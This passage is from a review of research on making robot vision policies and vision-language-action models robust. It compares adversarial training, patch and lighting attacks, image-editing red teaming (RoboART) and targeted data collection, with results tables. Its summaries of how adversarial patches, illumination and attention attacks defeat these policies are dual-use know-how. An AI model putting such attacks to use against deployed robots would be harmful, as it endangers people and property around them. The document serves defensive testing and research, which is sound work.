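| More examples of the same kind | 314 | 552 | 1,044 |
| Random contrast, brightness and blur | 321 | 489 | 933 |
| Original examples and attacker's scenes | 334 | 422 | 623 |

The attacker's scenes helped most where the obstacles were unfamiliar. The large gain in the last column is less informative because the algorithm's search targets the original modules. A new search against the retrained modules might find other weaknesses, as happened with Gleave and colleagues' humanoid runner.

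In the second task, a simulated arm had to reach a blue ball without touching red boxes. In tests with larger boxes than in training, the policy trained with the attacker's scenes had a 29 per cent lower control cost and a 37 per cent lower waypoint error than one trained with randomly changed images. In the third task, an aircraft had to find the centre line of a runway using images from a flight simulator. The policy had trained on afternoon images. In tests at night, training with the attacker's scenes reduced its control cost by 36 per cent and its waypoint error by 89 per cent, compared with training with randomly changed images.

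The night result has a serious weakness, which the paper acknowledges. The generator had trained on night images, so the attacker could supply information about darkness that the other training methods lacked, and part of the gain may come from that. The generator did not have this advantage in the other two tasks, so their smaller gains are better evidence that the search itself helps. All three tasks took place in simulation.

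### Do realistic attacks avoid the cost?

On ordinary scenes, the planar robot collided 334 times after adversarial training, compared with 389 times after training on the original data alone. It did slightly better when trained with additional ordinary examples or random image changes instead. Adversarial training did not cause a loss like the 26 points that Lechner and colleagues found at an allowance of 2.

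This difference is plausible because a pixel attack makes fine detail unreliable, including detail the network uses on ordinary images. When the attacker instead moves an obstacle and a planner supplies the new route, the policy is trained in the same skill it needs in ordinary scenes.

However, the two studies cannot establish that realism explains the difference in ordinary performance. Standard adversarial training replaces each image with its attacked version, whereas Agarwal and Chinchali added new scenes and kept all the originals, which alone could protect ordinary performance. They also recalculated the correct answer when an obstacle moved. The studies used different tasks, networks and measures, and a pixel allowance of 2 and a penalty κ on distance in latent space have no common scale. Agarwal and Chinchali's comparison included neither pixel attacks nor random codes from the same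 generator. A fair test would train the same policy with equal numbers of pixel attacks and generated scenes, mixed with the original data in the same proportion, and compare the results on ordinary tasks.

Training against physically possible attacks can also reduce performance under normal conditions. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) searched for illumination that makes a VLA fail. Simple training on altered images made the policies largely ignore colour and rely on shape. One defended policy still had a high success rate on greyscale images. But its success rate under normal light was at most 48.8 per cent on real tasks that depended on colour, compared with 78.8 per cent for the undefended policy, SmolVLA.

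The sorting arm could have the same problem. Suppose it has to put red cups on the left and blue cups on the right. If the training images show cups under lamps of many colours, a policy can reduce its loss on most of the images by ignoring colour and relying on the cup's outline. It will then grasp well under any lamp but put cups on the wrong side.

Watanabe and colleagues also developed an adversarial training method that preserves colour information. With it, SmolVLA succeeded in 95.0 per cent of colour-dependent tasks under normal light, 16 points more than without any defence, and in 88.8 per cent under attack. This suggests that training against light attacks does not have to reduce ordinary performance, and that the loss depends on what the training teaches the policy to ignore.

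### Adversarial fine-tuning of VLAs

By 2026 researchers were also training much larger policies against attacks, and the reported losses had become small. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for three VLAs under EDPA, an attack that optimises a patch within the camera image. The defence fine-tunes the visual encoder on images with such patches and leaves the rest of the policy unchanged. "Goal" and "Long" are groups of ten tasks each from the LIBERO benchmark.

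| Policy and tasks | Ordinary success, before and after | Success with patches, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Goal | 79.2% → 77.2% | 0% → 60.4% |
| OpenVLA, Long | 53.8% → 51.0% | 0% → 27.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 97.2% → 96.4% | 22.2% → 96.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Long | 93.2% → 92.6% | 10.0% → 85.2% |
| π0, Goal | 93.8% → 92.2% | 49.6% → 89.4% |
| π0, Long | 81.0% → 78.6% | 32.8% → 72.6% |

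Ordinary success fell by 0.6 to 2.8 points. With 500 runs per figure, chance could explain any one of these differences, but all six are declines, so adversarial training probably does reduce ordinary success slightly. The reduction is much smaller than on the gesture robot. Larger networks may be one reason, in line with the 2022 results. The type of attack also differs, since a patch changes only one region of the image.

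The gains look less secure when the attacker can adapt. When the researchers re-optimised the patches against the defended OpenVLA-OFT, its success rate fell from 96.2 to 85.4 per cent on the Goal tasks and from 85.2 to 43.8 per cent on the Long tasks. The defended policy still did much better than the undefended one, but about half of its apparent protection on the Long tasks depended on the attacker using old patches.

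A different attack removed almost all of the protection. After fine-tuning against EDPA, OpenVLA succeeded in only 2.8 per cent of Goal runs and 1.0 per cent of Long runs under an attack that disrupts the model's attention to the relevant objects. With another fine-tuning method, SARF, it succeeded in 73.0 and 43.2 per cent, and it also did better against EDPA.

Zhang and colleagues mention a further problem, "view collapse", which Waseda, Kurita and Echizen found in multi-camera VLAs after adversarial training. The name suggests that the policy comes to depend on one camera and neglects the others. Such a policy could pass a test that attacks only a neglected camera, then fail when something blocks the one it uses. Attacking both cameras at once is a harder test. The undefended OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 68.4 per cent of Long runs with a patch in the main camera's image, 48.2 per cent with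 one in the wrist camera's, and 10.0 per cent with patches in both. Even this test would not reveal view collapse directly; an engineer would have to black out each camera in turn and compare the policy's success before and after training.

### Moving a defence from one task to another

Adversarial fine-tuning is expensive, and the defence above took 50,000 training steps for each target policy. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a policy for new tasks could reuse the result. They subtracted the visual encoder's original parameters from its parameters after adversarial fine-tuning:

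Δ = θ(defended) − θ(original)

They then added Δ to the encoder of a policy specialised for other tasks, without showing that policy any attacked images. This works only if both encoders have the same architecture and started from the same parameters, because each number in Δ has to apply to the matching number in the other encoder.

With adversarial patches on both cameras, a Δ learned on LIBERO's "Spatial" tasks raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 22.2 to 87.2 per cent on the Goal tasks and from 10.0 to 68.6 per cent on the Long tasks. Without patches, the success rate fell by 4.2 points on Goal and 3.0 points on Long, more than it did after fine-tuning on those tasks directly.

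Averaging two updates from different groups of tasks gave less protection than the Spatial update alone. The two updates pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.09, so their average was shorter than either. The researchers multiplied the average by 1.35 to restore the typical length of the original updates. Success under attack then reached 95.4 and 79.4 per cent, and ordinary success was within a point of the undefended policy. Doubling the average instead reduced ordinary success to 86.4 and 76.8 per cent and weakened the protection. However, even the update rescaled by 1.35 lowered π0's ordinary success on the Long tasks by 5.2 points.

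The transferred defence had the same limits as the training it came from. With updates from training against EDPA, OpenVLA still failed almost every run under the attention attack, whereas with updates from SARF, its success rate on the Goal tasks was 71.8 per cent.

Finally, the researchers tested printed patches on a real arm controlled by π0, with 100 runs for each of four tasks in each condition. The undefended policies succeeded in 68.0 per cent of runs without a patch and 20.3 per cent with one. The transferred defence raised success with a patch to 45.8 per cent, close to the 48.5 per cent for policies fine-tuned on the target tasks. The paper reports success without a patch on the real arm only for the undefended policies, so it does not show whether the defence slightly lowers success there, as it did in simulation.

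## Testing a policy with edited camera images: RoboART

Engineers can also use a generator to predict which changes to a real robot's surroundings would most hurt its performance. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboART, a system built at Google DeepMind for this task. A red team is a group that plays the enemy to find the weaknesses of a plan. RoboART edits ordinary camera images to show changed conditions, then uses the edited images to estimate how often the policy would succeed under those conditions. The robot doesn't move during this test, and the edited images aren't used for training.

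### From a list of changes to edited images

The process starts with a list, written by people, of things that might change around the robot. The researchers chose twelve:

- red, green or blue light
- a red, green or blue mat under the objects
- a black bin, a white bin, a laptop or a candle near the objects
- a person close to the table
- a different table height

The researchers wrote an instruction for each change and gave it to Imagen 3, a diffusion model that can edit images, along with camera images from the start of ordinary runs. The instructions are long, mainly because they list what has to stay the same. The one for the bin, for example, specifies the bin's size, its place at the edge of the mat, and that it must not cover any object. For coloured light, they asked for an intense tint over the lower half of the overhead image and the whole wrist image.

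The edit for table height is cruder. Imagen only changed the colour of the mat, and a program then enlarged the part of the image that contained the table. The prediction for this condition therefore combines the effects of a new colour and a closer table.

Imagen can produce different pictures from the same instruction, so the program generated four candidates for each camera image. A critic, Gemini Pro 1.5, then compared the candidates with the original, decided whether any showed the requested change accurately, and picked the best. Gemini Pro 1.5 is a vision-language model, which gives text answers to questions about images. If it rejected all four candidates, the program discarded that camera image. The program gave the critic a shortened instruction because the critic rejected many acceptable edits when given the full one.

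The critic filters images for realism. Unlike the filter in *DORO*, it has no access to the policy's responses, so it doesn't remove an image just because the image is difficult for the policy. But it also doesn't estimate how likely a scene is, so an accurate picture of something that would never happen in that room can pass.

RoboART also does not search for harder images within each condition. Its critic selects the most accurate of four edits, whereas an attacker would select the most harmful one. The only adversarial step comes at the end, when the engineer compares the conditions to find those with the lowest predicted success.

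### Predicting failure from the policy's embedding

Before a neural-network policy computes an action, it turns its observation into a list of numbers, called an embedding. RoboART measures how far an edited image's embedding is from those of ordinary images. If the sorting arm's policy has learned to ignore the colour of the tablecloth, changing that colour should barely change the embedding, even though it changes half the pixels. The same edit can therefore move the embedding much further from the ordinary ones in some policies than in others.

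Let φ(o) be the embedding of an observation o, and let o₁, o₂ and so on be ordinary observations from the training runs. The anomaly score is

s(o) = min over i of [ 1 − φ(o) · φ(oᵢ) / ( ‖φ(o)‖ ‖φ(oᵢ)‖ ) ]

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, so the score is zero when they point in the same direction. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, with two ordinary images at (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) and an edited image at (0.6, 0.8). The cosines are 0.6 and 0.96, so the distances are 0.40 and 0.04, and the score is the smaller distance, 0.04. The researchers averaged the distances to the k nearest ordinary images in their experiments instead of using only the nearest. The score would be 0.22 with k = 2.

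The program then needs a threshold τ above which an image counts as an anomaly. It computes the scores of n ordinary images that the policy did not train on and sorts them from lowest to highest. If R is the policy's known success rate in ordinary conditions, then

τ = the score at position ⌈(n + 1) · R⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. This is a form of conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting thresholds with a guaranteed error rate. A new ordinary image will exceed τ with a probability of at most 1 − R. For each changed condition f, the program calculates the anomaly rate and the predicted success rate:

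α(f) = share of edited images with s(o) > τ

predicted success = 1 − α(f)

Suppose the sorting arm succeeds in 70 per cent of ordinary runs, and nine held-out images have scores of 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.11 and 0.15. Since (9 + 1) · 0.7 = 7, the threshold is the seventh score, 0.08. The engineer then edits ten images to show a dark blue tablecloth, and they score 0.05, 0.07, 0.09, 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.15, 0.18, 0.21 and 0.26. Eight of them exceed the threshold, so the predicted success rate is 20 per cent. If four of ten images with a desk lamp exceed the threshold, the predicted success rate with the lamp is 60 per cent, so the tablecloth is the more urgent problem.

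The prediction is approximately right in ordinary conditions because the threshold is set to label about 30 per cent of ordinary images as anomalies, whether or not the arm fails on those particular images. The conformal guarantee doesn't cover edited images, because they come from a different distribution. Only real trials can show whether anomalies predict failure under changed conditions.

### Predictions compared with real trials

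Majumdar and colleagues ran these trials on a Kuka arm with an overhead camera and a wrist camera. The arm had to grasp an object that an operator had marked in the image. A motion planner had collected more than 3,000 demonstrations, all under the same lighting and on the same pink mat.

The researchers trained two diffusion policies, which generate movements by removing noise, much as image generators produce pictures. The plain diffusion policy predicts detailed joint movements throughout. The hybrid policy does this only near objects. When the arm is far from any object, it predicts a single waypoint and leaves the path to a planner. Each policy succeeded in about 65 per cent of 30 trials in ordinary conditions.

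The team then set up all twelve changes in the laboratory and ran each policy at least 20 times under each change, more than 500 trials in total. RoboART's predictions used 100 edited images per condition. In a separate test, the researchers gave the anomaly detector the first real camera images from the trials instead of edited ones.

| | Hybrid policy | Plain diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Edited images: rank correlation | 0.8 | 0.7 |
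| Edited images: average error | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Real images: rank correlation | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Real images: average error | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The rank correlation compares the predicted order of the twelve conditions with the real one. It is 1 if the orders match and around 0 if they are unrelated. The average error is the average gap between predicted and real success rates, so an error of 0.10 is ten percentage points.

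In the most striking result, changing the table's height by a few centimetres reduced success from about 65 to about 10 per cent, whereas a person standing close to the table made little difference. An engineer could have guessed the opposite, since the demonstrations included objects in many positions on the table but nobody standing so near. RoboART correctly predicted that the height change would do more harm. It also correctly predicted that blue light and the new table height would each reduce the plain diffusion policy's performance more than the hybrid's.

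The paper describes these prediction errors as roughly within the noise of estimating a success rate from about 20 trials. If the true rate is 50 per cent, an estimate from 20 trials is off by about 9 points on average. Noise could therefore account for most of the hybrid policy's error of 10 points, but only about half of the plain diffusion policy's 19. The rank correlations are important evidence that the method distinguishes harmful changes from harmless ones, because a predictor that gave every condition the same success rate might also have a moderate average error.

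The results also depend on the settings. For the hybrid policy, the researchers compared each image with 3,000 ordinary ones and averaged the five smallest distances. With 200 ordinary images and the ten smallest distances, the average error rises from 0.10 to 0.23 and the rank correlation falls from 0.78 to 0.49. Using only the smallest distance is safer, because the error stays between 0.12 and 0.14 however many ordinary images are used. The plain diffusion policy needed different settings, and both headline results are among the best in these comparisons. An engineer with a new policy and no trials in changed conditions would have to choose the settings without knowing which work best.

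Using real photographs instead of edited ones doubled the prediction error for the hybrid policy, even though real photographs would be expected to give better predictions. Majumdar and colleagues point out that they had only about 20 real images per condition, which makes the anomaly rate less certain. However, with an otherwise perfect detector, the smaller sample would raise the expected error by only about three points. In the full system, flaws in the edits may have partly cancelled flaws in the detector.

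For the plain diffusion policy, the researchers also had to adjust the threshold by hand, because the usual calculation flagged most of the real images in the changed conditions. They suggest this happened because the set of held-out images was small, at 70, and the embedding was very large. They set the threshold as if the policy succeeded in 80 per cent of ordinary runs instead of 65. This adjustment makes the figures in the last column of the table a less convincing test of the detector.

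### Collecting real data in the predicted weak spots

RoboART's predictions can help engineers decide which new demonstrations to collect. RoboART predicted that the hybrid policy would have the lowest success under blue light, on a blue mat and at the new table height. The researchers physically set up these three conditions and spent about an hour in each collecting roughly 100 demonstrations. They then continued training the policy for 20,000 steps on batches of 80 per cent original and 20 per cent new data.

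The engineers used the edited images only to decide which data to collect. Every image in the new data came from a real camera, and every action came from a real movement. This avoids pairing a realistic image with the wrong action. It also limits the damage from a flawed edit, which at worst leads the engineers to collect data in a condition that was not a serious problem.

Success rates in the three conditions rose to between two and seven times their previous levels. Where the rate rose sevenfold, the policy must originally have succeeded in at most one run in seven. Success also rose by a factor of two to five under other colours of light and on other mats, for which the researchers had collected no data. Performance in ordinary conditions improved too, unlike in most of the adversarial training experiments on robots described earlier.

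These gains show that the additional data helped, but not how much the predictions contributed, because the researchers did not train a comparison policy on 300 demonstrations from randomly chosen conditions or from conditions that RoboART had predicted to be easy. The improvement in ordinary conditions suggests that some of the benefit may have come simply from more data and more training. The researchers also ran only one round, so they did not use RoboART to look for new weaknesses in the retrained policy and then collect data again.

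*Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (Zha, Badithela and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Majumdar, provides part of the missing comparison. It tests ways of dividing a fixed number of new demonstrations among factors such as lighting, camera position and table height. One method, called "Greedy", assigns all of them to the factor with the lowest measured success. With 100 new demonstrations, Greedy averaged a 58.5 per cent success rate across five simulated tasks, compared with 55.4 per cent when each factor received an equal share. On one task, it did 16 percentage points worse than equal shares.

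The weakest condition is not always the best place to collect data, because the policy may improve slowly there while a few demonstrations would fix another problem. Zha and colleagues therefore estimate how much each kind of data helps. They train several policies with different amounts of data for a pair of factors and fit the curve

success = 1 − a · N^b, with a > 0 and b < 0

where N is the total number of demonstrations. The curve rises quickly at first and then flattens. Choosing the pair with the steepest predicted gain raised average success to 66.9 per cent with 100 new demonstrations. The price is extra computation, since each curve requires several training runs, whereas RoboART needs only the policy that the engineer already has.

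### Changes that the edits miss

RoboART can find only weaknesses to changes that somebody has listed. It won't test a reflective table if nobody lists one, and it can't show that blue light and a raised table are worse together than separately unless someone requests that combination. Majumdar and colleagues propose running the method in rounds, with each new list containing changes similar to those that looked harmful in the previous round. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, have automated more of this process in a physics simulator. An evolutionary algorithm searches 25 numbers, still chosen by people, that set the positions of objects, the camera and the lamp, as well as some colours.

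Some changes don't appear in an image. If the tins on the sorting table are full instead of empty, the camera image looks the same, but the gripper may drop them. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest simulation for such cases, although it is difficult to make a simulator's camera images match real ones.

Imagen edited the overhead and wrist images separately when adding visible changes, so a bin could have a different shape or position in each. No real bin would produce such a pair of images, and a policy might give the pair an unusual embedding for that reason alone, making the prediction too pessimistic. The researchers suggest editing a three-dimensional model of the scene and rendering both camera images from it.

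The coloured-light edits left the shadows where they were, so they would miss the most important part of a lighting change for a policy that finds cups by their shadows. In the tests with added objects, the paper describes the real bins, laptop and candle as partly hiding other objects, but its editing instructions for the bin and candle forbid this. Majumdar and colleagues expect better commercial image editors to close some of these gaps between edited and real scenes.

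### When an unusual image does not mean failure

The prediction also uses only an image taken at the start of a run, before the arm moves. That image can't show that the gripper will later block the camera's view, or that a small early error will grow until the arm misses the cup. Majumdar and colleagues suggest editing images from several moments in each run and looking for anomalies across the sequence. That would cover more of the run, but the later images would still come from ordinary runs in which the policy had not yet gone wrong.

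An anomaly score is only an indirect measure of failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that a difference in what the robot observes does not always make the policy fail. For example, a person beside the table may change the policy's embedding, yet the robot may still grasp correctly.

The opposite mistake, predicting success where a policy fails, could be more dangerous. RoboART's score measures how strongly a policy's internal representation reacts to a change. If a policy fails because it responds too little to a change, as in the soup-tin examples from *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, its embedding may hardly change either, and a robust policy's embedding can change just as little. RoboART would then predict nearly normal success for the failing policy.

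Majumdar and colleagues accept that a gap remains between anomalies and failures, and propose testing other detectors. Work by Zha and colleagues gives some independent support for the current one. They fitted their curves using a similar measure of embedding similarity in place of measured success. In simulation, the data selected this way produced better policies than equal shares in five of six comparisons, although curves based on measured success did better than those based on embedding similarity in four of the six. Their images came from the target conditions, so the result supports the embedding measure but does not show whether image edits are accurate enough.

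A later Google DeepMind project replaced the anomaly score with simulated runs. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboART's prediction as a heuristic based only on the first edited images. In the later system, an image editor changes the overhead view, and a version of the video model Veo 2 generates the other three camera views from it, which addresses the problem of editing each view separately. The policy then acts inside a video world model for eight seconds, and people watch the video and judge whether the policy succeeded. As in RoboART, people choose the changes for the performance tests, whereas *StressDream* searches for them.

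The researchers compared their predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy on a two-armed robot. They tested the best version with new backgrounds, small and large distracting objects, and unfamiliar objects to pick up. The correlation between predicted and real success rates across these changes was 0.86, although the predicted rates were too low. The videos also show how a policy fails, which an anomaly score cannot do. For example, the policy reached for a more familiar banana when it was instructed to put a pink brush in a bowl.

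However, simulated runs introduce new errors. In one video from Choromanski and colleagues, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested whether world models could identify which of two similar scenes would make a policy less reliable. The best scores were 75.8 per cent for changes in an object's size, 68.5 per cent for changes in its position and 59.0 per cent for changes in its orientation. A model that handles one kind of change well can therefore still give engineers wrong predictions about another.

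## Random variation compared with variation aimed at weaknesses

A policy trained on generated scenes may improve simply because it has seen more variety, whether or not anyone searched for its weaknesses. RoboART did not rule this out, because it did not compare targeted data collection with collection under randomly chosen conditions. Engineers who train policies in simulators have long varied textures, lighting and layouts at random, which is called domain randomisation. A generator can now do the same for recordings of a real robot. If this random variety brings most of the benefit, searching for failures may not be worth the effort.

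### New appearances for old demonstrations

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *ReShoot*, turn one recorded demonstration into several that differ only in appearance:

1. A vision-language model describes the video from the main camera, then rewrites the description so that one attribute of the scene is different.
2. A program extracts an edge map from every frame, which is roughly a line drawing of the robot and the objects.
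3. A video diffusion model generates a new video from noise, guided by the edited description and the edge maps. It generates the main and wrist views separately, but uses the same description and random seed for both so that they are more likely to match.
4. Another network sharpens the frames, since blur would distinguish the generated data from the recordings.
5. The vision-language model rewrites the robot's instruction to match, for example from "black bowl" to "red metal bowl".

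Each new frame keeps the action and joint positions recorded at that moment.

The prompt for the first step lists six attributes: the background, an object's colour, an object's shape, the robot's appearance, the surface material and an added object. The model picks one and is instructed to vary its choice. It has no information about the policy, so the edits are untargeted, but they are not evenly spread. Object colour accounts for 37 per cent of them, surface material for 28 and background for 23. The video model also changes much more than the chosen attribute, because it receives only the edges of the original frames and must generate everything else.

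Kim and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT in three ways, using the same number of training steps for each. They tested each resulting model on LIBERO and on LIBERO-Plus, a version with altered scenes and instructions.

| Training data | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded demonstrations | 96.9% | 82.3% |
| Half recorded, half re-rendered | 96.5% | 85.5% |
| Re-rendered demonstrations | 77.0% | 64.3% |

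The mixture improved robustness by 3.2 points without a measurable loss on ordinary tasks. Success rose by 22.5 points when the camera had moved, the largest gain, and by 12.1 points under sensor noise, although the edits targeted neither. It did not rise under changed lighting, and it fell on the benchmark's reworded instructions.

The effect was larger on real robots. One arm learned from 43 demonstrations with a red cube, plus one re-rendering of each with a blue cube. When both cubes lay on the table and the instruction named the blue one, it succeeded in 9 of 21 trials, compared with none for a policy trained only on the demonstrations. A second arm learned four tasks from 100 demonstrations with black objects and 700 re-renderings in other colours. It succeeded in 19 of 40 trials with recoloured objects, again compared with none. However, the researchers knew the tests would change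 the colour, so they generated re-renderings with colour changes. The results show that re-rendering can prepare a policy for a change someone has anticipated, but not whether untargeted variation would help.

Kim and colleagues suggest that seeing one movement in many appearances makes a policy rely less on appearance in general, so that "diversity across edits matters more than any single attribute". The gain with a moved camera fits this idea, but they did not compare training on edits of a single attribute with training on varied edits, so it remains untested. A result in *ARSTAG* (2026) suggests instead that a single attribute can be decisive if the policy is sensitive to it and the test changes it. In a simulated screw-grasping task, a policy trained with every kind of random variation succeeded in 77.5 per cent of runs. When training left out variation in the table and robot geometry,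 the policy still succeeded in 70.0 per cent, but when training left out varied backgrounds, it never succeeded.

Simple image changes can also provide useful variety. In *Augmentron*, Tandon, Doriwala and colleagues (2026) replaced half of their real demonstrations with re-rendered versions, keeping the total the same. Across three real tasks, success with unfamiliar objects on the table rose from 18.0 to 45.3 per cent. When the training set was doubled instead, corrupting the background with masked noise gave 52.0 per cent, about the same as the 53.3 per cent from RoboEngine, an earlier generative method. Augmentron reached 66.0 per cent, but with three times the original amount of data. Any claim for a generator, targeted or not, therefore needs a comparison with simple image noise.

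### When the recorded action is still correct

Reusing a recorded action is valid only if the edit leaves the correct action unchanged:

a*(edited observation) = a*(original observation)

Changing the wall colour meets this condition, but moving the cup does not. A new object on the table is harmless unless it is in the path of the recorded movement, in which case the arm would hit it.

*PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction when adding distracting objects to wrist-camera images. It places each object away from the gripper's path and rejects any edit that would change the target, the grasp or the obstacles to avoid. With this training alone, an object held near the wrist camera diverted a real arm in 36 per cent of trials, down from 68 per cent. Training with random noise and missing image data instead reduced the figure only to 60 per cent. *F4R* (2026), which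 randomises simulated scenes around recorded failures, also rejects scenes that make the task infeasible or change its meaning.

Whether a colour change is harmless depends on the task. If the sorting arm puts every cup on the left, a program can recolour a cup and keep the recorded action. If red cups go left and blue cups go right, recolouring a red cup blue makes that action wrong. ReShoot's rewritten instructions solve the problem when they name the object, but not when they only tell the arm to sort by colour. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that object outlines can drift from their recorded positions, and that the pipeline does not check the finished video against the new instruction.

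When an edit changes the correct action, engineers can discard the example or obtain a new action. Agarwal and Chinchali used a planner to get the new action. In their red-teaming of VLAs, Zhao and colleagues instead ran the policy several times in each altered simulated scene and trained it on its own shortest successful run. This let them move objects, but only in scenes the policy could already solve some of the time.

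### Spending a small budget on harmful changes

D'urso, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Just More Demos*, use the policy's own responses to decide which altered scenes to train on. Their scenes come from a physics simulator, which can render the same moment twice, once normally and once with a visual change, while the robot and the objects to be handled stay exactly where they were. The changes affect the colours of the table and background, the lighting, irrelevant objects near the target, or a patch of cloth under it. Four strengths of each and six combinations make 22 conditions. None should alter the correct action, so any change in the policy's output is a warning sign. The researchers call its size the action drift:

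dᵢ = average over t of ‖ N(π(o′ₜ)) − N(π(oₜ)) ‖

Here oₜ and o′ₜ are the ordinary and altered observations, and N rescales the parts of the action to make them comparable. Calculating the drift requires no rollouts, yet ordering the conditions by drift gave nearly the same ranking as ordering them by failure rate, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.95 in the two tasks.

Choosing only the examples with the most drift could yield many copies of the same mistake. D'urso and colleagues therefore summarise how each altered example changes the action in a list of numbers rᵢ, and calculate a similarity A between examples that is 1 for identical responses and close to 0 for unrelated ones. From all the candidates, they select a set R of at most K examples that maximises

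Σᵢ wᵢ · [ max over j in R of A(rᵢ, rⱼ) ]

The weight wᵢ can be the same for every candidate or increase with the candidate's drift. A program builds the set by repeatedly adding the example that raises the sum most.

Suppose two lamp positions make the sorting arm reach too far left, with drifts of 5 and 4, and a checked cloth makes it stop too high, with a drift of 3. The lamp positions have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0 to the cloth. If the weights equal the drifts and two examples can be chosen, choosing both lamp positions gives 5 + 4 + 0 = 9. Choosing the cloth and the lamp position with the larger drift gives 5 + 4 · 0.9 + 3 = 11.6, so the rule selects that pair.

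The researchers tested the rule on two simulated tasks, passing a cube between two arms and stacking one cube on another. They fine-tuned the same starting policy on each selection, paired with the original actions, and averaged success over the 22 conditions and three training runs.

| Selection | Cube transfer, 20 examples | Cube stacking, 30 examples |
|---|---|---|
| No added examples | 30% | 32% |
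| Random | 56% | 60% |
| Random, balanced across kinds of change | not reported | 63% |
| Highest drift | 74% | 63% |
| Coverage rule | 96% | 76% |
| Random, 500 examples | 100% | 89% |

In cube stacking, choosing the highest drift did no better than balanced random choice, and only the coverage rule clearly helped. Policies trained on 30 examples of a single kind of change improved on that kind, but each still failed every run in at least one of the 22 conditions. This fits Zha and colleagues' mixed results when they devoted a whole data budget to the weakest factor.

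Part of the coverage rule's advantage may come from the test, because the 22 candidate conditions are also the test conditions. If each random draw picks one of them with equal probability, 20 draws miss about nine. With colours, shadows and distracting objects absent from the candidates, the rule reached 57 per cent in cube transfer, compared with 11 per cent for random choice. The gap was smaller in cube stacking, at 48 per cent compared with 42 per cent.

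The equal budget also counts only the examples used for training. The rule must first score a much larger pool of candidates, which is quick in a simulator and took D'urso and colleagues about 15 minutes on one graphics card. Producing the pool with a video diffusion model would take far more compute. Once an engineer has produced it, training on all of it may be better, since 500 random examples outperformed the 20 or 30 selected ones. The rule is most useful when each selected example requires further work, such as a new demonstration on a real robot. D'urso and colleagues propose this use but have not tested it on hardware. In image classification, *ActiveAugment* (2026) also found that choosing alterations by the model's weaknesses helped less as the budget grew.

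A policy that ignores its cameras has no drift, so low drift isn't always a good sign. Liu and colleagues also make edits that should change the action, such as moving the target, and measure how much of the required change the policy produces. A policy gets a high score only if it reacts to these edits and stays steady under harmless ones.

### Hard scenes and varied scenes

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether difficulty alone is enough. They compared three ways of choosing simulated scenes, each with 3,200 runs of the policy. The first sampled at random near the ordinary settings. The second searched only for a high failure rate. The third, their method, searched for failures and favoured scenes that produced different internal embeddings in the policy. The table gives average success on the ordinary tasks and on held-out scenes from all three methods.

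| Training | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 52.2% | 61.4% | 67.2% |
| Random scenes | 49.4% | 70.1% | 68.7% |
| Search for failures | 45.5% | 64.8% | 79.1% |
| Search for varied failures | 56.1% | 79.2% | 80.9% |

For two of the three policies, training on scenes found by searching only for failures worked worse than training on random scenes. The scenes from this search clustered around a few configurations, and Zhao and colleagues think the policies overcommitted to them. Searching for varied failures worked best on average for all three policies, and for two of them it beat random training even on the held-out random scenes.

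The strength of the random baseline depends on how widely it samples. When the researchers sampled π0.5's scenes uniformly from the whole permitted range, the policy averaged 75.7 per cent on the same four tests, more than halfway from the narrow random baseline's score to the varied search's. For π0-FAST, the same wide sampling found no scene in which the policy succeeded only some of the time, so it yielded no useful training data. A search is therefore more useful when most random scenes are too easy or too hard.

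### The comparison that would isolate the search

To measure the effect of choosing samples adversarially, an experiment would have to use the same generator for every group and train each group in the same way on the same number of samples. One group would receive randomly chosen samples, and another would receive the samples with the highest policy loss relative to the recorded action.

Neither ReShoot nor *It's Not Just More Demos* makes this comparison with a generative model. ReShoot uses one but doesn't select edits by the policy's weaknesses. *It's Not Just More Demos* (D'urso et al.) keeps the training equal, but it uses a simulator and selects by drift, which is how much the policy's movement changes when the image changes. Drift can disagree with loss, which measures the error against the correct movement. Suppose the correct movement is 4 cm to the left and the policy moves 2 cm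 left on the ordinary image. If it still moves 2 cm when a checked cloth is added, the drift is zero and the error is 2 cm. If it moves 4 cm when a new lamp is added, the drift is 2 cm and the error is zero. Selecting by drift would therefore favour the lamp image, which the policy already gets right.

Other recent work on robots also seems to lack the full comparison. *Seeing Realism from Simulation* (2026) comes close, since it uses policy loss and visual diversity to choose which simulated trajectories a video generator re-renders. It reports gains of 13 and 15 points for two VLAs, but these come from the whole method and do not isolate the effect of the selection. *FATE-VLA* (2026) found more failures with guided tests than with random ones, but this result does not show whether guided tests are more useful for training. Outside robotics, *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data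 with Deliberate Practice* (2025) steers a diffusion model towards images that the network being trained is uncertain about, so the necessary tools exist.

*Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares random and policy-guided changes to the same share of the training data. The guided method blends unrelated pictures into camera images, more strongly where the policy's visual features depend less on the pixels. In real trials, changed scenes reduced success by 18 points after training with random blending and by 5 points after training with guided blending. But the guided method protects whatever the policy relies on, whereas an attacker would change it. If the sorting arm finds cups by their shadows, guided blending would tend to preserve the shadows.

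A fair experiment would also need a third group, chosen for both loss and variety, because the results of D'urso and Zhao suggest that choosing by loss alone might work badly. Researchers should report how many samples the generator made and how many the policy trained on, and test the policies from every group on real scenes that played no part in the selection.

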